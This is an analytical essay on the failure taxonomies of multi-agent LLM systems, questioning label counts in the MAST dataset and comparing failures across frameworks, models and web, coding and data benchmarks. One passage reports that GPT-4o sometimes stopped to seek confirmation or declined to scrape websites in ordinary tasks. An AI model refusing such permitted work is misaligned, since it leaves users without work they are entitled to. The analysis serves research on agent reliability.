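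Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, a catalogue page for the dataset, gives one average of the released labels for each pairing of framework and model. Puzzlingly, the average with GPT-4o is 0.1544 for both ChatDev and MetaGPT. If it is the fraction of the 14 modes marked as present, each framework received an average of 2.16 labels per trace, or 281 labels over 130 traces (the 100 tasks plus the 30 of the older ProgramDev set).

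The published result allows ChatDev and MetaGPT to have the same total number of failures only if MetaGPT's extra verification failures exactly offset its fewer failures in the other two categories. I calculate from the published ratios that this would require between 52 and 55 percent of ChatDev's labels to concern verification. Yet verification was ChatDev's least common category in the first version of the paper.

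AppWorld, OpenManus and HyperAgent also tie in the catalogue, each with an average of 0.0881, or 37 labels in 30 traces. Even if the three systems had the same true failure rate, they would tie exactly only about once in 400 times, so an error in the released labels or in the catalogue seems more likely. Recounting the labels in the raw files, separately for the 100 shared tasks, would show whether the published GPT-4o result holds in the released data. Until someone does this, that result deserves less confidence than the open-model results below, which the catalogue doesn't cover.

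The same problem affects the comparison of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet inside MetaGPT. Stanford AIMS Lab gives an average of 0.1743 for Claude, or 2.44 labels per trace, about 13 percent more than the 2.16 for GPT-4o. The difference of 0.28 has a standard error of at least 0.20, so it could easily be chance. The GPT-4o figure also includes the 30 older tasks. So there is no good evidence that either model fails more often overall in MetaGPT. The models could still fail in different ways, because different kinds of failure can add up to the same total.

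### Two open models

Cemri and colleagues also ran both frameworks with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B, two open-weight models trained for programming, and published how many traces showed each failure mode. The shares in this table are calculated from those counts.

| Base model | Framework | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | ChatDev | 78% | 12% | 10% |
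| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | MetaGPT | 24% | 15% | 61% |
| CodeLlama-7B | ChatDev | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| CodeLlama-7B | MetaGPT | 52% | 24% | 24% |

With Qwen, ChatDev and MetaGPT fail in almost opposite ways. Developers should look first at ChatDev's design, especially step repetition, and at MetaGPT's verification. With CodeLlama, they fail in much more similar ways, and MetaGPT has the larger share of design failures.

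The distances, also arithmetic, are:

| Comparison | Distance over three categories |
|---|---|
| ChatDev and MetaGPT, both with Qwen | 0.55 |
| ChatDev and MetaGPT, both with CodeLlama | 0.11 |
| Qwen and CodeLlama, both in ChatDev | 0.33 |
| Qwen and CodeLlama, both in MetaGPT | 0.37 |

Changing the framework shifts the failure profile more than changing the model does when the model is Qwen, but much less when it is CodeLlama. The average shifts are nearly equal, at 0.33 for a change of framework and 0.35 for a change of model.

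The gap with Qwen is too large to be due to chance. ChatDev had 293 labels and MetaGPT 213, and two samples of those sizes from the same source would differ by about 0.05. The gap of 0.11 with CodeLlama is less certain, because labels cluster within traces.

The judge's errors probably didn't create the gap with Qwen either. If the judge recognised 77 percent of real failures and had a 3 percent false alarm rate for both frameworks, correcting for its errors would widen the gap from 0.55 to about 0.65. The error rates would have to differ between frameworks to produce a false gap. They might, since the judge has to assess a long conversation from ChatDev but a short sequence of documents from MetaGPT.

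The counts with Qwen can also be set beside the GPT-4o result:

| Failures in MetaGPT relative to ChatDev | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 60 to 68% fewer | 78% fewer (51 against 230) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 60 to 68% fewer | 6% fewer (32 against 34) |
| Task verification | 1.56 times as many | 4.5 times as many (130 against 29) |

MetaGPT has fewer design failures and more verification failures than ChatDev with both models, which suggests that these differences come from the frameworks. It also has far fewer inter-agent misalignment failures with GPT-4o, but this difference almost disappears with Qwen. The Qwen runs therefore don't support the conclusion a developer might draw from the GPT-4o result alone, that exchanging documents prevents misunderstandings between agents.

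### The effect of a framework depends on the model

These four sets of runs can test the earlier assumption that the framework and the base model each add a fixed amount to a failure rate. With Qwen, switching from ChatDev to MetaGPT lowers design failures by 1.79 per trace and inter-agent failures by 0.02, but raises verification failures by 1.01. If the effects were additive, the switch would produce the same changes with CodeLlama.

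ChatDev with CodeLlama had roughly 3.6 design, 2.8 inter-agent and 1.6 verification failures per trace. Applying the change gives this prediction for MetaGPT with CodeLlama:

$$(3.6 - 1.79,\;\; 2.8 - 0.02,\;\; 1.6 + 1.01) \approx (1.8,\; 2.8,\; 2.6)$$

As shares, these predictions are 25, 39 and 36 percent. The observed shares are 52, 24 and 24 percent, a distance of 0.27 from the prediction. Assuming that the framework multiplies the rates works no better, because it predicts more than seven verification failures per trace (1.6 times 4.5), and MAST has only three verification modes. So the framework and the model interact, and one can't assume that ChatDev's effect with one model will hold for another.

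How often ChatDev repeats steps may depend on the model. Step repetition occurs in nearly all of ChatDev's traces with either open model, but in the copy of MAST-Data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, only 2 of the first 10 ChatDev traces with GPT-4o have this label. Ten traces are few, but even the upper end of the 95 percent interval, about 51 percent, is well below the rate with the open models. However, the GPT-4o traces come from the older ProgramDev tasks, and the doubts about the GPT-4o labels apply to them as well. If the difference is real, ChatDev's conversations allow agents to repeat steps, and some models do so far more often than others.

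### Why a weak model may hide a framework's own failures

The gap may be small with CodeLlama because a weak model fails before the framework's particular weaknesses can affect the run. For instance, agents can't approve a program after an inadequate test until they have produced a program worth testing. If the model can't follow the instructions for the first step, the run fails there in both ChatDev and MetaGPT, and the labels mostly describe the model. Cemri and colleagues' runs do not test this hypothesis.

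*MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for running multi-agent methods under the same conditions, includes an example from another framework, AgentVerse. AgentVerse first asks the model to name a fixed number of agents in a strict format. The agents start working together only after this step, so runs that end in a format error contain little or no cooperation to study. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a model twice the size of CodeLlama-7B, format errors caused 57 percent of AgentVerse's failures on the mathematics benchmark MATH and 53 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

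On a third benchmark, the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, format errors caused only about 22 percent of the failures. (The published percentages for that benchmark add up to 102, so one of them is slightly wrong.) The same model and framework thus got past the formatting stage more often on some tasks than on others. *MASLab* also presents AgentVerse as an outlier, although its analysis found similar errors in two other methods. Strict formatting is a design choice, so these failures are partly due to the framework. A more forgiving parser might prevent many of them without changing the model.

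Another mechanism is purely arithmetical. The more often every mode occurs, the less room frameworks have to differ in their shares. If every trace showed every mode, any framework's shares would be 36 percent design, 43 percent inter-agent and 21 percent verification, because MAST has five, six and three modes in those categories. ChatDev's traces with CodeLlama have eight of the 14 possible labels on average, and their shares are only 0.09 away from this profile, compared with 0.43 for ChatDev with Qwen.

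The judge may also inflate the failure counts by marking many modes in a long, incoherent trace that a human would treat as symptoms of one basic problem. Human labels for a few dozen CodeLlama traces would help separate this effect from real failures.

The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the frameworks differ much less in verification failures with GPT-4o than with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. If stronger models always led to larger differences, GPT-4o should show at least as large a difference, as it does for inter-agent failures. Running several sizes of one model family in both frameworks would be a better test, because the models would differ less in their training. If the hypothesis is right, the difference between the frameworks should grow with model size, at least until the larger models rarely fail.

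Anyone who uses a cheap model to look for weaknesses in a framework before using an expensive one could therefore make the wrong repair.

### Pooling the two profiles

The Qwen runs also show with real data how pooled percentages depend on the composition of a dataset. ChatDev has 230 design, 34 inter-agent and 29 verification labels, and MetaGPT has 51, 32 and 130. Suppose each framework keeps these rates, and only the proportion of traces from each one changes. The results are arithmetic:

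| ChatDev's part of the traces | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| 50% | 56% | 13% | 31% |
| 80% | 70% | 12% | 18% |

The largest failure category depends on the share of traces that come from each framework. Verification failures are the largest category when 20 percent of the traces come from ChatDev, but design failures outnumber them almost four to one when 80 percent do. Design failures make up 56 percent of the failures in an even mixture, compared with 78 percent for ChatDev alone and 24 percent for MetaGPT alone. A developer who chose repairs from the even mixture would start with design, which is the right choice only for ChatDev.

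These results follow from the weighting rule in the previous section, that a pooled share is an average of the systems' shares, weighted by the number of traces and the labels per trace. In the even mixture, ChatDev has half the traces but 58 percent of the weight because its traces have more labels.

Pooling ChatDev's 100 Qwen traces with its 100 CodeLlama traces produces an even larger imbalance, with CodeLlama getting 73 percent of the weight. The pooled design share is 54 percent, while a plain average of the two profiles would be 62 percent. Giving every system the same number of traces, as Cemri and colleagues did in their 210-trace comparison, therefore does not give every system the same influence. Equal influence requires calculating each system's shares first and then averaging them. That average would still be a poor guide to ChatDev or MetaGPT, but the system with the most faults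 would not dominate it.

### Successful and failed runs

Cemri and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs within each framework to find out which failure modes are fatal and which still allow a system to succeed. A mode looks fatal if it appears only in failed runs, and harmless if it appears equally often in both. Later work on IT incidents draws the same distinction.

The comparison rests on very few runs. The failure rates on the 30 ProgramDev tasks imply about 10 successes and 20 failures for ChatDev, and about 12 successes and 18 failures for MetaGPT. Each successful ChatDev run therefore changes a failure mode's rate among the successes by 10 percentage points. A mode that never appears in those 10 runs could still occur in up to about 28 percent of all successful ChatDev runs.

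Failed runs are also in the majority, so a rare mode can easily appear only among them by luck. If a mode occurs in $k$ of 30 runs and has nothing to do with success, the probability that all $k$ are among the $F$ failed runs is

$$P = \binom{F}{k} \Big/ \binom{30}{k}$$

| Runs with the mode | ChatDev: chance that all of them failed | MetaGPT: chance that all of them failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 60% |
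| 2 | 44% | 35% |
| 4 | 18% | 11% |
| 6 | 7% | 3% |
| 7 | 4% | 2% |

A mode seen only twice, both times in failed ChatDev runs, is almost no evidence of a link to failure. To meet the usual 5 percent standard, a mode that occurs only in failed runs has to occur at least seven times in ChatDev or six in MetaGPT. If a mode occurs in seven failed ChatDev runs and one successful run, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 15 percent, compared with 4 percent without the successful run. Testing 14 modes in each of two frameworks also makes 28 comparisons, of which one or two could meet the standard by luck.

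A single run with many labels can make several failure modes look fatal at once. On Hugging Face, the first 10 ChatDev traces with GPT-4o have 15 labels in total for the first 12 modes. Five of the traces have none of these labels, and one has nine. Only that one is labelled with unawareness of termination conditions, information withholding, ignored input or premature termination. If that run failed, all four modes would appear only among failures, but the evidence would be a single trace, and relabelling it could remove all four.

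Claims that a run can succeed despite a failure mode are easier to support. If the labels and the verdicts of success are correct, a few successful runs with flawed verification are enough to show that flawed verification doesn't always ruin a program. A larger sample could change only the estimate of how often such runs succeed.

Even a reliable association between a failure mode and failed runs would not show that the mode causes the failures. A run that is already failing may go on longer and give agents more chances to repeat steps or lose track of the conversation. The judge may also find more faults in a trace that visibly ends in failure. To show that a mode causes runs to fail, one would have to prevent it in otherwise identical runs and see whether more of them succeed.

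## One framework on mathematics and general-knowledge questions

Running one framework on several benchmarks should show how much of its failure profile comes from the task. Cemri and colleagues did this for AG2 on school mathematics (GSM-Plus), general knowledge (MMLU) and olympiad problems (OlympiadBench). Errors in the published figures make the comparison much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

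### A conversation with a scripted partner

All the AG2 runs used MathChat, which pairs a Student agent with an Assistant agent. In the published traces, the assistant is a language model that reasons and writes code, and an agent called mathproxyagent runs the code and returns the output.

In *MathChat*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) ran this proxy on fixed rules instead of a language model. It sends the problem with instructions that let the assistant solve it with one program, reason without code, or work in steps and use Python for the calculations. If the assistant's reply contains code, the proxy runs it and returns the result. Otherwise, it sends a standard message that starts with "Continue". The conversation ends only when the assistant puts its final answer in a LaTeX box or the two reach the message limit, which was 15 in the paper's tests. *Auto Generated Agent Chat*, AG2's tutorial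 for its version of MathChat, also gives the boxed answer as the stopping condition.

The proxy also has rules for some common faults. If the assistant sends the same query twice, the proxy replies with a reminder to try a new approach. After three errors in a row, it sends a prompt to reconsider the step and, if the step seems right, to solve it without Python. If a message contains both code and a boxed answer, the proxy returns the result of the code and continues the conversation, so the assistant can't end the run by guessing what its program will print.

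Because the proxy is a script, "inter-agent misalignment" has a narrower meaning here. In one trace, the assistant has to find the size of a concert audience according to Courtney, which the problem gives as 48. It calculates the true size, subtracts it from 48 and answers 8. Cemri and colleagues label this as task derailment, an inter-agent mode, but the assistant made the mistake by itself. In another run with this label, it correctly finds that John spent $4,500 on animals, but then answers with the $5,500 he had left. A high misalignment rate in MathChat is therefore weak evidence that agents cooperate badly.

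### How a missing number keeps the conversation going

In one of the AG2 problems, Monica is making gift bows, but the problem leaves out how much ribbon she has and how much each bow needs. The assistant correctly replies that nobody can solve the problem without this information. Its reply contains no code and no boxed answer, so the proxy tells it to continue. The assistant repeats that it needs more information, the proxy sends the same message again, and so on. Cemri and colleagues label the trace "unaware of termination conditions".

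The assistant is right and the proxy follows its rules. But those rules give the proxy no way to end a conversation when the correct response is that there is no answer, and the initial instructions don't mention missing information. Cemri and colleagues later wrote a prompt that tells the assistant to put "None" in the box in such cases.

The endless conversation should be rare on MMLU, since the assistant can always put one of the listed options in the box. It is more likely on the altered problems in GSM-Plus. *GSM-Plus* (2024) reports that 25 models performed significantly worse on altered versions of questions they had already solved. The failure thus requires both MathChat's stopping rule and a question without an answer. A developer whose users only ask solvable questions would gain little from fixing it.

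### The published rates and their errors

Cemri and colleagues give the following rates per trace for AG2. The shares in brackets are arithmetic.

| Benchmark | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus | 0.53 (24%) | 1.33 (60%) | 0.37 (17%) | 2.23 |
| MMLU | 1.06 (40%) | 1.01 (38%) | 0.60 (22%) | 2.67 |
| OlympiadBench | 1.19 (39%) | 1.21 (39%) | 0.67 (22%) | 3.07 |

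The distance is 0.20 between GSM-Plus and OlympiadBench but only 0.02 between MMLU and OlympiadBench. If these distances are taken at face value, changing the benchmark can matter more than changing the framework did with CodeLlama (0.11), but less than changing the framework did with Qwen (0.55).

However, Cemri and colleagues write that GSM-Plus had far fewer misalignment and design failures than the other two benchmarks, although their table shows it with the highest misalignment rate. This could be a misprint. If the rate should be 0.33, the text is correct and misalignment is the least common category on GSM-Plus. That would match the first version of the paper, which tested AG2 on GSM-Plus and reported fewer inter-agent failures than failures of the other two kinds. The distance between GSM-Plus and OlympiadBench would fall to 0.13, and a developer would no longer start with misalignment.

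The table also lists GPT-4o as the base model for all three benchmarks, but the paper's list of runs shows GPT-4o-mini for MMLU, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the large GSM-Plus batch, and GPT-4 for another 30 GSM-Plus traces. The MMLU rates probably come from GPT-4o-mini, because the released data include that model and the paper lists it only for the MMLU runs.

The GSM-Plus rates probably come from the 30 GPT-4 traces. The released data have no separate entry for GPT-4, so these traces may be filed under GPT-4o. Counts of 16, 40 and 11 labels in 30 traces would also give the rates of 0.53, 1.33 and 0.37 after rounding, and three arbitrary two-decimal figures would all match whole counts in 30 traces only about 3 percent of the time. If the traces are misfiled, the error may not matter much, because MathChat solved 84.75 percent of a GSM-Plus sample with GPT-4 and 84.25 percent with GPT-4o.

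A bigger problem is that the same numbers of labels appear for other systems. For ChatDev and MetaGPT on the 30 ProgramDev tasks, Cemri and colleagues publish how often each mode occurred in successful and in failed runs. Converting these percentages back into numbers of runs gives identical counts for the two frameworks in all 14 modes. By category, the counts are:

| System and benchmark (30 traces each) | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification |
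|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev on ProgramDev | 16 | 10 | 11 |
| MetaGPT on ProgramDev | 16 | 10 | 11 |
| AG2 on GSM-Plus, as published | 16 | 40 | 11 |
| AG2 on GSM-Plus, if 1.33 should be 0.33 | 16 | 10 | 11 |

The chance that two independent sets of 30 runs would agree on all 14 counts is well under one in a million. Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue also implies the same total of 37 labels for each of AppWorld, OpenManus and HyperAgent, whose tie already looked suspicious. The simplest explanation is an error that gave several systems the same set of labels. If so, the GSM-Plus rates contain no information about AG2, and the comparison of successful and failed runs in ChatDev and MetaGPT is unreliable.

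This is not certain. The published ChatDev figures include no run with ignored input, but one of the first ten released ChatDev traces has that label, so the published and released labels can't be identical. Comparing the labels trace by trace across systems would settle the question. Until someone does this, the GSM-Plus rates are an unsafe basis for any conclusion.

The distance between the remaining two benchmarks, MMLU and OlympiadBench, is 0.02, which is less than the roughly 0.03 typical of two samples of these sizes from the same source. Yet the benchmarks differ in subject, difficulty and answer format, and probably in base model. These differences may matter little to MathChat's shares, or they may cancel out, for instance if a weaker model fails on moderately hard questions in much the same way as a stronger model fails on very hard ones. If the labels for these runs are sound,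 the result is modest evidence that a framework's profile can stay the same when the benchmark changes.

### Format errors in AgentVerse

*MASLab*'s analysis of AgentVerse, described earlier, is a cleaner comparison because it used the same framework and model (Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct) on three benchmarks. Format errors ranged from about 22 percent of the failures on GPQA-Diamond to 57 percent on MATH, and the rest were wrong answers. The distance between those two profiles is between 0.35 and 0.37, depending on how one corrects the GPQA-Diamond percentages, which don't sum to 100. The distance between MATH and MMLU-Pro is only 0.05.

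Format errors can dominate a failure profile because runs that don't meet a required format can't go on to show later failures, such as poor cooperation or a careless final check. Those later failures therefore become rarer even if the agents haven't improved.

It is tempting to conclude that mathematics makes the model worse at following the format. But these are shares of failures, and they also depend on how often the remaining runs go wrong. Let $\phi$ be the fraction of all runs that end in a format error, and let $w$ be the fraction of the other runs that end in a wrong answer. Then

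$$\text{share of format errors} = \frac{\phi}{\phi + (1-\phi)\,w}$$

Suppose that 20 percent of runs end in a format error on every benchmark (an invented figure). For $w$, we can use AgentVerse's error rates with the larger Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. *MASLab* reports these as about 17 percent on MATH, 28 percent on MMLU-Pro and 54 percent on GPQA.

| Benchmark | Published share of format errors | Share if 20% of runs always end in one |
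|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57% | 59% |
| MMLU-Pro | 53% | 47% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 22% | 32% |

This example produces the same order and most of the gap, even though the model in it follows the format equally well on all three benchmarks. Format errors make up a smaller share of failures on GPQA only because the questions are harder and produce more wrong answers. The figures are only an illustration, since the smaller model would probably make more mistakes than the 72B model. *MASLab* could separate the two explanations by reporting the number of format errors per run.

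Format errors also depend on the model. On MMLU-Pro, AgentVerse scored far below the other methods with the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen-2.5, but was not an outlier with the 32B and 72B versions.

A benchmark's scoring rule can count a run as a failure even when it solved the problem. *MASLab* measured AgentVerse's accuracy on MATH, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at 79.0 percent when a language model extracted the final answer and compared it with the correct one, but at 25.6 percent under a common rule-based check. If both methods scored the same outputs, the language-model scorer accepted at least 72 percent of the runs that the rule-based check failed. The language-model scorer was almost certainly more accurate, since its verdicts matched human judgements 98.6 percent of the time, compared with 27.3 percent for the rule-based check. A study that labels only failed runs could therefore base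 much of its failure profile on runs that solved the problem.

### Difficulty or answer format

Difficulty changes the shares only if it increases some failures more than others. Wu and colleagues' analysis of MathChat on competition problems suggests how this could happen. In some failed runs, GPT-4 chose a poor plan but calculated correctly, while in others it chose a sound plan but made a mistake in the algebra or code. MAST has no failure mode for a wrong mathematical idea, so a run with a poor plan gets a label only if something else also goes wrong, such as an inadequate check. Harder problems could therefore shift labels towards verification even if the agents work together as before.

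Wu and colleagues also show that difficulty can vary widely while the answer format stays the same. All their problems came from the hardest level of MATH, and every answer had to go in a box. With GPT-4, MathChat solved 60 percent of the algebra problems but 18 percent of the intermediate algebra problems. They did not report failure types by topic. Applying MAST to those runs would show how the mix of failures changes with difficulty when the framework, model and answer format are held constant.

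Answer format could also affect MathChat's failures. An MMLU answer is one letter, while competition answers are often more elaborate. Two problems in AG2's tutorial require interval notation, and another asks for a list in decreasing order. Each such instruction adds a requirement that the assistant could break, and breaking it would count as a system-design failure. But the rates of system-design failure for OlympiadBench and MMLU, 1.19 and 1.06, are close enough that the difference could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini may also follow instructions less reliably than GPT-4o, which would raise the MMLU rate and hide an effect of the format.

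The AgentVerse results suggest that the strict format causes the format errors, and that the difficulty of the questions affects what share of the failures they make up. The two effects could be measured separately by giving MathChat the same MMLU questions with and without the answer options, using a single model. Removing the options also makes the questions harder, because the system can no longer guess or eliminate wrong answers. The fairest comparison would therefore use sets of questions on which MathChat is equally accurate in the two formats.

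## Web tasks compared with coding, data and file tasks

MAST-Data has little evidence on web tasks. Its only runs on the open web are 195 traces of Magentic-One on GAIA. The dataset doesn't include Magentic-One on any other benchmark or any other framework on GAIA, so the effects of the framework and the web can't be separated. AppWorld's agents call documented functions rather than navigate web pages.

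*OWL* (2025) gives a failure profile for another multi-agent system on GAIA. Limited tools, mostly those for the web and for images and other media, account for 33 percent of the system's errors, planning for 21 percent and the limits of the base model for 19 percent. These percentages are consistent with a total of 52 errors, 17 of them due to limited tools. MAST has no failure mode for inadequate tools, so a MAST judge would have to leave those errors out or assign them to another failure mode. The OWL profile therefore can't show whether Magentic-One's failures are specific to that system, even though the benchmark is the same.

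### Three frameworks on three kinds of task

Running the same frameworks on several kinds of task gives a better comparison. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) tested TaskWeaver, MetaGPT and AutoGen (now called AG2) on web crawling, data analysis and file operations, using both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. TaskWeaver makes a plan, then writes and runs code for each step, while AutoGen's agents work through a more flexible conversation.

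In all three kinds of task, the agents write code. For example, a web-crawling task might ask how many functions a documentation site lists, and the agents write a program to count them. The study therefore compares code that reads web pages with code that reads tables and files, and doesn't test agents that click through a site.

The paper gives success rates as percentages and a total of 34 tasks. The only split that fits every percentage is 12 web tasks, 18 data tasks and 4 file tasks. It also reproduces the reported total of 104 failures in 204 runs. The counts in this table are arithmetic:

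| Base model | Framework | Web crawling (12) | Data analysis (18) | File operations (4) | All (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | TaskWeaver | 2 (17%) | 12 (67%) | 3 (75%) | 17 (50%) |
| GPT-4o | MetaGPT | 4 (33%) | 10 (56%) | 2 (50%) | 16 (47%) |
| GPT-4o | AutoGen | 2 (17%) | 9 (50%) | 2 (50%) | 13 (38%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | TaskWeaver | 6 (50%) | 10 (56%) | 4 (100%) | 20 (59%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | MetaGPT | 3 (25%) | 12 (67%) | 2 (50%) | 17 (50%) |
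| GPT-4o-mini | AutoGen | 5 (42%) | 8 (44%) | 4 (100%) | 17 (50%) |

Web crawling had a lower success rate than data analysis in all six rows. Over all runs, the agents failed 50 of 72 web attempts (69 percent), 47 of 108 data attempts (44 percent) and 7 of 24 file attempts (29 percent). The uncertainty in the 26-point gap between web and data is hard to estimate because each task was attempted six times. If the six attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 7 points. If all six always succeeded or failed together, it would be about 18 points, and the gap could be chance. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two, so web crawling was probably harder, though 12 web tasks are few to support a general claim.

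There are only four file tasks, too few to support any comparison. A perfect score on them is compatible with a true success rate as low as 51 percent.

Lu and colleagues also conclude that the frameworks have distinct specialisations, with MetaGPT excelling at web crawling when it runs on GPT-4o. The claim about MetaGPT rests on four solved tasks, against two each for TaskWeaver and AutoGen. With GPT-4o-mini, MetaGPT came last. Across both models, TaskWeaver succeeded in 8 of 24 web attempts, and MetaGPT and AutoGen in 7 each. These results provide no evidence that any of the three is better suited to web tasks.

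The base model seems to matter more. With GPT-4o, the three frameworks together solved 22 percent of web attempts and 57 percent of data attempts. With GPT-4o-mini, they solved 39 and 56 percent, so the gap between web and data fell from 35 points to 17. Lu and colleagues say that web crawling is hard because the agent has to work out from the HTML, the code behind a page, where the wanted item is. But then one would expect the stronger model to do better, and it did worse. Their reading of the logs suggests why. GPT-4o often made a valid plan and then stopped, either to ask for confirmation or because it declined to scrape a website. They call this overthinking, which is an odd name for a refusal. Part of the web failure rate may thus come from the model's safety training, and a model with different training could have a much smaller gap. (The difference between the models on web tasks is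 only six attempts out of 36, so chance could also explain some of it.)

The three authors who read the logs sorted the causes of failure by phase:

| Phase | Main kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| Planning | A wrong breakdown of the task, repeating a failed plan, or a plan the other agents can't carry out |
| Execution | Not using available tools, faulty code, or a badly set up environment |
| Response | Losing parts of the conversation, breaking the required format, or reaching the limit on rounds |

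The paper illustrates the most common failure in each phase with a case but doesn't break the causes down by task or framework. In the web case, the program that counts functions assumes that every HTML tag of a certain type marks a function, but such pages also use the tag for navigation and definitions, so the count is wrong. In a data case, the agent looks up a column whose name contains an extra space, gets an error, tries to fetch the whole row, gets nothing and keeps failing until it runs out of rounds. This counts as a response failure, but it could equally count as a planning failure, since the agent didn't learn from its errors.

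The study shows that success depends on the kind of task but leaves open whether the mix of causes of failure does too. The data tasks came from an existing benchmark and the web tasks from GitHub and Stack Overflow, so the two sets may differ in much more than whether they use the web. Researchers could test the web's effect by giving the agents the same table twice, once as a file and once inside a web page, and labeling the causes of failure.

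### Web research and software repair in TRAIL

TRAIL, a dataset from the company Patronus AI, labels errors in GAIA research tasks and SWE-bench software repairs. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, had four annotators go through each trace step by step, mark where each error occurs and rate its impact as low, medium or high. The roughly 20 error types fall into three groups:

- Reasoning errors include made-up facts, misread tool outputs and broken formats.
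- System execution errors include refused logins and timeouts.
- Planning and coordination errors include forgotten context, excessive tool calls and drifting from the goal.

Over both halves, 42 percent of the 841 errors are formatting errors or failures to follow instructions, and system execution errors are rare.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts the errors in each half by impact. The last three rows of this table use those counts, and the other rows use counts from Deshpande and colleagues. The rates and shares are calculated from the counts, and the two papers' published totals differ slightly.

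| | GAIA | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | A manager and a search agent (Open Deep Research) | One agent (CodeAct) |
| Base model | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Traces | 118 | 31 |
| Steps per trace | 8.3 | 32.6 |
| Errors per trace | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Errors per step | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| High-impact errors | 47% | 11% |
| Medium-impact errors | 32% | 68% |
| Low-impact errors | 21% | 21% |

Repair traces had more errors per trace than web research traces but fewer per step, because they were about four times as long. Nearly half of the errors in web research were high-impact, compared with about one in nine in repair. Web research also had more high-impact errors per trace, at 2.3 against 0.8, so its higher share isn't only due to repair having more minor errors.

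TRAIL doesn't establish that mistakes do more damage on web tasks than on coding tasks, because the benchmark, the framework, the number of agents and the base model all change together between its two halves. Web mistakes may do more damage, since a researcher who trusts a wrong page may have the wrong answer, whereas a programmer can often recover. Some errors could also only happen in the half with more than one agent. In one trace, the manager says it will call the search agent, but its code only prints the request, so the search never starts.

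The instructions differ too. To provoke errors, Deshpande and colleagues added constraints to the repair prompt, such as limits on how much text the agent may print. Printing too much then counts as an error. Some of the medium-impact errors in repair therefore come from the prompt, and a developer repairing software without these limits should expect fewer of them. Planning errors are also harder to see in the repair traces because, as Jia and colleagues point out, CodeAct doesn't write out a high-level plan. Running both agent set-ups on both benchmarks with one model would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

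Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anomalies to Failures*, keep the model constant across tasks. They took 50 failed GLM-4.6 runs each from web research, function calling and software repair, and kept only those for which two AI annotators agreed on a full account of what caused the failure. That left 29 web research runs, 36 function-calling runs and 35 repair runs. The differences between these counts could be chance, but the filter favours failures that are easy to explain, so any profile computed from the remaining runs would be biased towards them.

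### How a recent agent fails in the browser

Studies of agents that operate a browser give more detailed evidence on web failures, but they mostly test single agents, which can't have inter-agent failures. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, a much newer model than those in MAST-Data, on 165 tasks. The tasks used working copies of a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, a map and the software site GitLab. In the best setting, the agent had a structured memory, written directions for most tasks and up to 25 actions, and it failed 102 tasks. Reviewers gave each failed run one main label, for the first error that materially reduced its chance of success.

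| Main failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling up and down without progress | 32 | 31% |
| Exploration unfinished when actions ran out | 13 | 13% |
| Premature answer | 13 | 13% |
| Invalid action format | 9 | 9% |
| Incomplete form or edit | 8 | 8% |
| Repeating exactly the same action | 7 | 7% |
| Wrong value or entity | 6 | 6% |
| Click without effect | 4 | 4% |
| Repeated searches | 3 | 3% |
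| Unsupported guess | 3 | 3% |
| Navigation loop | 2 | 2% |
| Other | 2 | 2% |

A profile like this might arise because the agent has to find things on long, cluttered pages that change, and because there is usually no test suite to check the answer.

### Pages that change

A correct answer can count as wrong if a website has changed since the benchmark was written. Sites may also block the agent or go offline. These failures should be more common on the live web than in a fixed code repository, and the data support this. *WebFovea* (2026) sorts 100 tasks on live websites by the best result over all its runs. The agent solved about 55. In 13, the reference answer was out of date or used another definition, for instance global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. In another 16, the site was unreachable from the researchers' network. The paper attributes only about seven tasks to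 capability gaps or wrong decisions by the agent, although the categories are approximate and overlap. Researchers who test their own agent have some incentive to blame the benchmark, but a changed page is easy to verify if the benchmark stores a dated screenshot with every answer, as *WebFovea* recommends.

Using fixed copies of websites solves only part of the problem. *WebNavigator* (2026) sorts failures on WebArena, the larger benchmark from which WebArena-Lite was drawn, into four types. It gives shares for three of them, which total 80 percent, so the fourth type, errors in the reference answers or unexpected website behaviour, should make up the other 20 percent. Gan and colleagues found a smaller problem of the same kind. In their best setting, the automatic evaluator rejected 114 runs, but human reviewers judged that 12 of these had completed the task.

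### Finding the right page and the right element

An agent on the web must find the right page, then the right button, field or figure on it. This should cause navigation errors and misplaced clicks, but how often it does varies widely between studies.

*GTA* (2026) examined 100 failed tasks that required information from several web pages. In 90 of them, the agent didn't reach all the pages it needed. In *WebNavigator*, by contrast, choosing the wrong page or none caused 12 percent of failures, and none on tasks that involved several sites. There, 59 percent of failures happened after the agent had reached the right page, when it misread something, missed a condition or gave the answer in the wrong form.

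The frameworks are a likely reason for the difference. WebNavigator looks up its destination in a stored graph of the site and computes a path to it, so it has a tool for the navigation problem that the agents in *GTA* failed to solve. The tasks and probably the models differ as well. Of these two studies, the claim that web agents fail at navigation is true only of *GTA*. A developer whose agent already has a map of the site should probably work on how it reads pages.

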